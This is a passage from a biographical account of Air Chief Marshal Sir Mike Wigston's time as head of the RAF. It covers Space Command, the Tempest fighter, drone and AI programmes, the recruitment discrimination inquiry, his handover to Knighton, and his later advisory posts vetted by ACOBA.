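The 2021 review also funded new work, including UK Space Command. Wigston established the command at High Wycombe on 1 April 2021, as he told fellow air chiefs that July in *The Chief of the Air Staff's speech at the Global Air Chiefs' Conference* (2021). The RAF runs it for all the services. It took over the radar station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire and the Space Operations Centre, which tracks objects in orbit and warns of collisions. Wigston argued that armed forces and civilian life now depended on satellites, and that Russia and China were testing ways to disable them.

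The government gave military space projects £1.4 billion over ten years, on top of about £5 billion for Skynet, the forces' communications satellites. The RAF planned a group of British surveillance satellites and explored a joint radar project with the United States that could detect objects 22,000 miles away. Strategic Command, a joint headquarters, decided what the forces needed from space, and the RAF was responsible for building and running the service for them.

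Britain wants a new fighter, Tempest, to replace the Typhoon from the late 2030s. The review committed £2 billion over four years to the wider programme, which also covers drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and the network that connects them. Wigston promoted Tempest at home and to other air forces, but governments chose the partners. In 2021 he named Italy and Sweden as partners and was exploring work with Japan. In 2022 the leaders of Britain, Italy and Japan set up the Global Combat Air Programme to build the aircraft; Sweden was not included. According to Forces News' *Airpower*, the three countries signed two further development contracts in 2026 and still aim to have the aircraft in service by 2035.

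Wigston himself set the RAF the aim of reaching net-zero emissions by 2040, when British law required the country to do so by 2050. He chose the earlier date because he expected the government to bring its own deadline forward and thought that changing how the RAF powered its aircraft and bases would take decades. He wanted the RAF to have its first zero-emission aircraft, a trainer for cadets and new pilots, by 2030. In *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference* (2022), he said that more than 30 air and space chiefs had signed a declaration on working together on climate change.

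Fuel was the main obstacle. In 2021 the RAF set a world record for the first flight on entirely synthetic fuel, and its aircraft could already use a 50/50 blend of sustainable and ordinary fuel. Wigston said they would use the blend if the supply were assured, but the supply depended on commercial producers and airlines, over which he had no authority.

### Drones, uncrewed jets and AI

When the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered Wigston's later work for Faculty AI, it wrote that he had had "overall responsibility for the implementation of AI into the air force". The MOD told the committee that he had overseen the adoption of AI into Air Command's capability, but neither named a specific system. In his speeches as chief, he discussed AI mainly as a subject for research and experiment. It was one of the technologies in the £2 billion combat air programme, and he wanted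 to test how it could improve training in Gladiator, a network of linked simulators.

He planned to connect Gladiator to Nexus, the RAF's "combat cloud", which is software that combines data from many sensors into one picture and sends it to whoever needs it. The RAF developed Nexus itself. In one test, its staff carried the equipment onto a Voyager aircraft and had a command network working at 25,000 feet within 15 minutes.

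In July 2021 Wigston compared the arrival of drones to the start of the jet age. He said that 216 Squadron, the RAF's drone test unit, had flown swarms of more than 20 very cheap drones against air-defence systems to confuse and overwhelm them. He intended to declare the swarms operational in little more than a year, with more than one squadron. On 28 March 2022 the RAF declared that the squadron had shown an "operationally useful and relevant capability", which was more modest than the declaration he had promised and did not mention a second squadron. That July, Wigston said that the squadron and its partners would have tested five types of drone in 13 trials over three years.

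A minister, James Cartlidge, gave a very different account in March 2024, when he told the Commons that 216 Squadron had carried out no swarming-drone trials because the money and people had gone elsewhere (Jennings, 2024). Wigston had also credited the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office, the government's defence laboratory and industry, so they may have run the trials without the squadron. But that would not explain what the squadron had demonstrated by March 2022. The work eventually led to StormShroud, a drone that jams enemy radar. 216 Squadron made the drone's first in-service flight in June 2025, according to the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight*. By 2026 the RAF had a small deployable force of them after more than five years of research, according to Osborne's *RAF Readies StormShroud Swarms To Break Adversary Air Defenses*.

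The RAF ordered 16 Protectors, larger drones that were to replace the Reaper, and these were also late. In 2021 Wigston said that Protector would enter service in 2023 and be operational in 2024, but in February 2023 the first aircraft was still in the United States. The MOD had caused much of the trouble in 2017, before Wigston became head of the RAF, by delaying the programme two years to save money. That delay added almost £187 million to the cost. Wigston told MPs that he would not choose to fly Protector or Reaper freely in skies as dangerous as Ukraine's, but that an aircraft that could stay up for 40 hours suited many other operations.

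Mosquito was meant to be a step beyond these, an uncrewed jet that could fight beside piloted ones. The RAF had awarded a £30 million contract for a demonstrator, and in September 2021 Wigston said he was confident it would fly in British airspace by the end of 2023. In June 2022 the MOD announced that it had cancelled the project. Wigston said the next month that the RAF had learned a great deal from it about digital design and manufacturing, but now wanted aircraft it could bring into use much sooner. He promised competitions for industry, ending in a "fly-off".

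In July 2026 the MOD presented another uncrewed wingman, Storm Fighter, at the same annual conference. Thomas (2026) compared it with Mosquito in *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?* Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, now head of the RAF, expects uncrewed fighters to start flying in British airspace in 2027, four years after the date Wigston gave for Mosquito.

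## The recruitment inquiry, the handover to Knighton and work since 2023

In Wigston's last year as chief, the RAF's head of recruitment resigned over an order to give women and ethnic minority recruits priority for training places. An inquiry later found that the RAF had unlawfully discriminated against white men in 2020 and 2021, under pressure to meet targets that Wigston had set. The findings came out in June 2023, after he had handed over to Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton. Wigston has since advised companies in defence, technology and consulting.

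### The targets and the law

Wigston wanted women to make up 40% of the RAF's recruits by 2030 and ethnic minorities 20%. BBC News' *RAF diversity targets discriminated against white men* described these as shares of the whole force, but Personnel Today described them as shares of recruits. Personnel Today's version is much more likely. In remarks to staff that later leaked, Wigston spoke of raising the ethnic minority share of recruits from 6% in 2019 to 20% by 2030. Most of the people who would be serving in 2030 had also already joined, so the make-up of the whole force would change more slowly than that of its recruits.

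His main reason was that the RAF was competing for skilled people in a tight jobs market and needed to recruit from the whole population. He told the Defence Committee in February 2023 that the gender balance among aircrew was "woeful", a word he borrowed from the Chief of the Defence Staff. The RAF did not yet have a woman ready to fly the F-35. MPs blamed the weight of the pilot's helmet, which ruled out lighter people, but Wigston said the helmet had turned no woman away and the problem was how few women came through flying training.

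According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British law allows positive action, meaning proportionate steps to help under-represented groups, such as reserving places for them on a training course. The rules for hiring and promotion are much tighter. An employer may prefer someone from such a group only to break a tie between candidates of equal merit, and may not have a general policy of favouring the group. Anything beyond that is usually positive discrimination, which is unlawful.

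In 2020 and 2021 the RAF moved 161 women and ethnic minority candidates onto initial training ahead of others. It believed that the rules on training applied, rather than those on hiring, because these candidates had already passed its selection tests. But candidates did not have a job until they had a place on the course, so choosing who went first was part of hiring. The RAF moved these candidates up because of their sex or ethnicity, without first finding that they were equal to the people they overtook. All of them had passed the same minimum standard, but that did not make the choice a tie-break between equal candidates. Burges Salmon wrote that the RAF had decided in 2020 to put forward more than 220 such candidates, and that in some cases it put forward no white men.

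All 161 were enlisted recruits, who join below officer rank, so some MPs and newspapers were wrong to assume they were trainee pilots. The phrase "useless white male pilots", which some accounts attribute to Wigston, may have contributed to the confusion. It came from an email that a squadron leader at the RAF's selection centre sent in January 2021 (Cutler, 2023, *RAF told to 'stop choosing useless white male pilots' in leaked email*).

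### The order of August 2022

BBC News reported that Group Captain Lizzy Nicholl took over recruitment and selection after the RAF had moved the 161 candidates forward. She served under Air Vice-Marshal Maria Byford, the chief of personnel, who reported to Wigston, according to Personnel Today.

Wigston said the RAF realised at the start of 2022 that it had been applying the wrong part of the Equality Act. Even so, on 3 August an email instructed recruiters to "sequence inflow into our service" in a way that would improve diversity. Sky News saw the email, and Newsio's *RAF chief criticised for ‘cringeworthy’ response over order* (2023) reprinted its report. The order would have given women and ethnic minority recruits priority for places on training courses. Nicholl, who had legal advice that this would break the law, resigned in protest, and the RAF never carried out the order.

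The press soon reported the story. Wigston posted a statement on the MOD's internal network on 16 August, and the Ministry of Defence (2023) later released it under the Freedom of Information Act. He called the reports inflammatory and assured staff that there was no pause in recruitment and no change to entry standards, because favouring particular groups in that way would be unlawful positive discrimination. He made "no apology" for doing everything possible to attract people from under-represented groups, and said that the RAF's leaders unanimously supported positive action within the law. The statement was accurate in that the RAF had not carried out the order, but it did not mention that someone had issued the order less than two weeks earlier, or that the head of recruitment had resigned over it.

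Nine days later he was more conciliatory. He wrote that people were asking legitimate questions, encouraged staff to report their concerns, and promised that the Air Force Board would discuss diversity and behaviour on 7 September. Forces News' *RAF chief stands by 'ambition for greater diversity'* reported that Wigston stood by his aims after the board had met the defence secretary. That month the RAF also admitted mistakes in how it had offered training places.

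Wigston ordered an inquiry in September 2022, according to a later statement by Knighton on behalf of the RAF. Knighton, then his deputy, told MPs that he himself had commissioned the report in November. The two accounts are consistent if Wigston took the decision and Knighton set up the work. The inquiry was internal and non-statutory, meaning it had no legal power to compel evidence. Because it concerned the RAF's own chain of command, the RAF asked the Army to run it, and a retired major general led it.

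### Wigston's evidence to MPs

The inquiry was still under way when Wigston and Knighton appeared before the Defence Committee on 1 February 2023. Tobias Ellwood, the chair, said that the pressure had come down a chain of command with Wigston at the top, and asked, "did the wrong person resign?"

Wigston said he was very sorry Nicholl had felt she had no alternative. He maintained that her case involved no discrimination because the order was "never implemented". Mark Francois replied that this was only because she had resigned rather than implement it. Wigston would not discuss the circumstances during the inquiry, and Ellwood, who expected the matter to reach a tribunal, agreed that the committee should not press him.

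He was more open about 2020 and 2021. He told the MPs that the RAF had confused the end of recruitment with the start of training and had therefore relied on the wrong part of the law. He said he had seen nothing to suggest that anyone had given an order they believed to be unlawful, and he denied that there had been "active discrimination against white men". Five months later, however, his successor accepted that the RAF had discriminated against some men. Wigston's denial is also hard to reconcile with his own explanation at the hearing. If the RAF had used the wrong part of the law to decide who started first, the people it held back had lost out because of their sex or race, whatever anyone intended.

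Derek Twigg asked several times who had approved the August order. Wigston replied that many people were involved in such directions and that the inquiry would look into it. He said of his own part, "I set the direction, and I set the aspirational targets".

Wigston's fullest admission was that the targets had put "intolerable stress" on recruiting staff, which he called a failing of the organisation. The RAF had written his long-term goal into its strategy and then its business plan, and from there it passed into the yearly objectives of individual recruiting officers and sergeants, who could not meet it. He had apologised to recruiting staff in person, but he did not apologise for the goal itself, which he still thought right for an air force that wanted to recruit from every part of British society.

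Sarah Atherton was more worried about how the RAF treated people who raised concerns. Wigston gave the example of a junior officer in a careers office who had questioned the legality of an instruction in 2020 or 2021. The RAF took legal advice, found that the officer was right and dropped the instruction. The example shows that a challenge could work, but also that the RAF had been warned about the law on recruitment well before Nicholl resigned.

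Atherton also asked about the Red Arrows, the RAF's aerobatic team, where a separate inquiry had looked into inappropriate behaviour. Wigston said that the RAF had dismissed two pilots and punished three other members of the squadron. He was frustrated that this had happened while he led the RAF, given his own 2019 review of such behaviour.

### The leaked remarks

In April 2023 Sky News published extracts from a transcript of an online meeting between Wigston and the RAF's ethnic minority network. The Telegraph's *RAF boss was ready to ‘test limit of the law’* reported that he had told the network that "all-white, all-male lists of anything are unacceptable" and that he was prepared to go to the limit of the law if progress was too slow. The remarks were evidence, as his critics said, that the pressure came from the top, but being prepared to go to the limit of the law does not mean telling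 people to exceed it.

Newsio's *RAF boss says he is ready to test the limit* (2023), a reprint of the Sky News report, quotes an anonymous source who made a more damaging claim. The source said Byford had written to her staff in June 2022 that Wigston would accept three years of distortion to the RAF's "operational inflow requirement" for the sake of the diversity goals. That means he would let the RAF take in fewer of the people it needed, or take them in the wrong order, if that improved the diversity figures. Sky News understood that the inquiry had this claim in its evidence. If the account is right, it links Wigston closely to the thinking behind the August order. But it is an anonymous, second-hand report of what he wanted, and Wigston assured MPs that the drive for diversity had not affected the front line.

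### The findings of June 2023

The RAF published the 72-page report on 29 June 2023, four weeks after Wigston left. It largely vindicated Nicholl. The MOD's summary, which BBC News quoted, described the pressure on her as "significant, and at times unreasonable". Her resignation letter had made criticisms that later proved justified, and her decision to go was "understandable and reasonable". The inquiry did not uphold her complaint of bullying by individuals or the institution. BBC News reported that she still expected to take the RAF to an employment tribunal.

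The inquiry found that recruiting staff had raised concerns at the time about the handling of the 161 candidates. The people in charge had believed they were "pushing the boundaries" of positive action, not breaking the law, according to Forces News. This supports what Wigston had told MPs about good intentions in 2020 and 2021. It is a weaker defence of the August 2022 order, because by then the RAF had recognised its mistake and Nicholl had legal advice that the order was unlawful.

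Newsio's *Royal Air Force illegally discriminated against white male recruits* (2023) reported that the inquiry also criticised senior leaders for setting ambitious targets without reliable forecasts of what recruiters could achieve. This criticism applies to Wigston more than to anyone else, because he had set the targets, which the RAF now admitted were unrealistic. But the inquiry did not name or blame any individual, so Twigg's question about who had approved the order still had no public answer.

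Knighton apologised without reservation to the men affected, to the recruiting teams and to Nicholl. Thirty-one of the men had probably missed a £5,000 joining bonus because the RAF had held them back, and the RAF offered them the money. Knighton accepted all 12 of the inquiry's recommendations, which included a better whistleblowing policy and clearer guidance on the difference between positive action and positive discrimination. Wallace called the treatment of the applicants "wrong", but stressed that the RAF had not lowered its standards, since everyone it had moved forward had passed the same tests.

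### The extension and the handover

Wigston's three-year term was due to end in the summer of 2022. He stayed for a fourth year under an arrangement made when Admiral Sir Tony Radakin became Chief of the Defence Staff in late 2021, according to Forces News' *RAF chief to stay in role until 2023*.

There is no sign that the recruitment affair shortened Wigston's term, though it certainly damaged his last year. Some accounts say that he resigned early because of it, but the decision that he would leave in the summer of 2023 came months before Nicholl resigned, and he left as planned. The London Gazette (2023), the official record, states that Knighton succeeded him on 2 June and that Wigston "is retiring from the Service". King's College London later wrote that he had completed a four-year term, although it was announcing his appointment there and had no reason to be critical.

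The government named Knighton as the next chief in March 2023. He was an engineer and the first head of the RAF from a non-flying branch. In the RAF's *Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton appointed new Chief of the Air Staff*, Wallace praised Wigston for delivering a "lean, effective, modernised force", though he had told MPs a few months earlier that pilot training had gone backwards. Radakin credited Wigston for Space Command and his work on the new fighter. Such tributes are customary and are weak evidence.

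Wigston handed command to Knighton at Cranwell, where he had taken it himself in 2019. The ceremony included a parade and a flypast, and more than 400 guests attended. Wigston had served for 37 years. In his last message he thanked personnel and their families and listed Space Command, new aircraft and "a pioneering approach to sustainable air operations" among the achievements of his term, according to Forces News' *Outgoing RAF chief thanks personnel and families in final message to service*. He also said that the RAF led defence in recruiting and keeping people. But in the 2023 attitude survey, RAF personnel's satisfaction with service life was at its lowest since the survey began in 2007, according to Forces News' *Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton officially takes over command*. Knighton became Chief of the Defence Staff in September 2025.

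### Advisory work since 2023

Former senior officers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before they took outside work. The committee considered the risk that a company was rewarding someone for decisions made in office or buying inside information and contacts. It could advise a waiting period and set conditions, but applicants were responsible for following them. The Civil Service Commission has since taken over this kind of advice, as its letter to another former official in *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026) shows.

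ACOBA published letters on eight posts for Wigston. It published such letters only once the applicant had started or someone had announced the job.

| Organisation | What it does | Wigston's role | Date of ACOBA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | University | Visiting professor, unpaid | By January 2024, when he joined |
| Earendel Associates | Briefings and reports for private clients | Associate, paid | January 2024 |
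| Faculty AI | AI software and consulting | Strategic adviser, paid | April 2024 |
| MyDefence | Danish anti-drone equipment | Director, paid | April 2024 |
| Intrepid Growth Partners | Canadian fund that invests in AI companies | Senior adviser, paid | June 2024 |
| Boston Consulting Group | Management consulting | Senior adviser, paid | November 2024 |
| Caeli Nova | Emergency oxygen systems for aircraft | Senior adviser, paid | April 2025 |
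| Alloyed | Design and manufacture of metal parts | Senior adviser, paid | Between December 2024 and June 2025 |

ACOBA set mostly the same conditions each time. Wigston could never use privileged information from his service. For two years after leaving, he could not lobby the British government for the organisation or advise the organisation on government bids and contracts. For all seven paid jobs, he also could not advise on the UK defence market or use foreign contacts from his time in office to win business.

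At King's, Wigston would lecture occasionally and mentor students. Because the role was unpaid, ACOBA saw little risk and asked only for a three-month wait and the standard conditions.

The job at Faculty AI needed more thought, because Wigston had been responsible for bringing AI into the RAF and the company already had a contract with another part of the MOD. Although Faculty filed its announcement of the appointment under "Defence", his role was in internal strategy. He would report to the chief executive and advise senior managers on how to organise the company, expand abroad and develop staff, according to Faculty (2024). ACOBA accepted that he had played no part in the MOD's dealings with Faculty, so the job did not look like a reward. But it saw a risk that his contacts and his knowledge of what the armed forces needed might give Faculty an unfair advantage as it sought more defence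 work. ACOBA therefore barred him for two years from advising the company or its clients on the UK defence market, and from any direct contact with the MOD or the rest of government on Faculty's behalf.

MyDefence, which makes radio equipment that detects and disrupts drones, was closer to his old job because he had been responsible for the RAF's use of the same technology. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2024) relied on the fact that the company had no dealings with the MOD and that he would work on its business in Europe and the United States.

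ACOBA was less convincing on Earendel Associates, where Wigston was to brief clients on geopolitics with a focus on space. It wrote that the role did not overlap with his responsibilities in office, although he had set up UK Space Command. But it barred him from advising on any policy or operation he had been responsible for, which addressed much of the overlap.

When ACOBA reviewed Wigston's job with the Boston Consulting Group, it recorded that he had no part in the MOD's contracts with the firm and had met it only at regular online seminars on technology. It advised a 12-month wait, which had already passed. But in February 2023 Knighton had told MPs that the firm helped to build the RAF's computer model of pilot training, and Wigston had said that some of the figures he gave them came from the model. ACOBA's letter does not mention this work. Knighton was in charge of it, and nothing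 suggests that Wigston awarded the contract. Still, the firm had worked on the problem that Wallace had told Wigston to put first, and ACOBA should have considered that publicly. ACOBA also left him free to advise the firm on diversity and inclusion, the only one of his former responsibilities that it exempted.

The last three jobs were further from government. ACOBA said he was to advise Intrepid on AI in aerospace and defence, mostly in the United States. At Alloyed, an Oxford company, he joined a committee that advises the chief executive on defence strategy, especially abroad. He was to help Caeli Nova, based in Switzerland and Britain, with its growth plan. For Alloyed and Caeli Nova, ACOBA extended the lobbying ban to the armed forces of other NATO countries.

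The two-year bans must have ended by October 2025, about six months after the advice on Caeli Nova, because ACOBA wrote in January 2024 that three months had passed since he left the service. Since the bans ended, only the duty not to use privileged information has limited what he can do for these companies. ACOBA's letters give no end dates for the posts, and it is unconfirmed which of them he still held in 2026.
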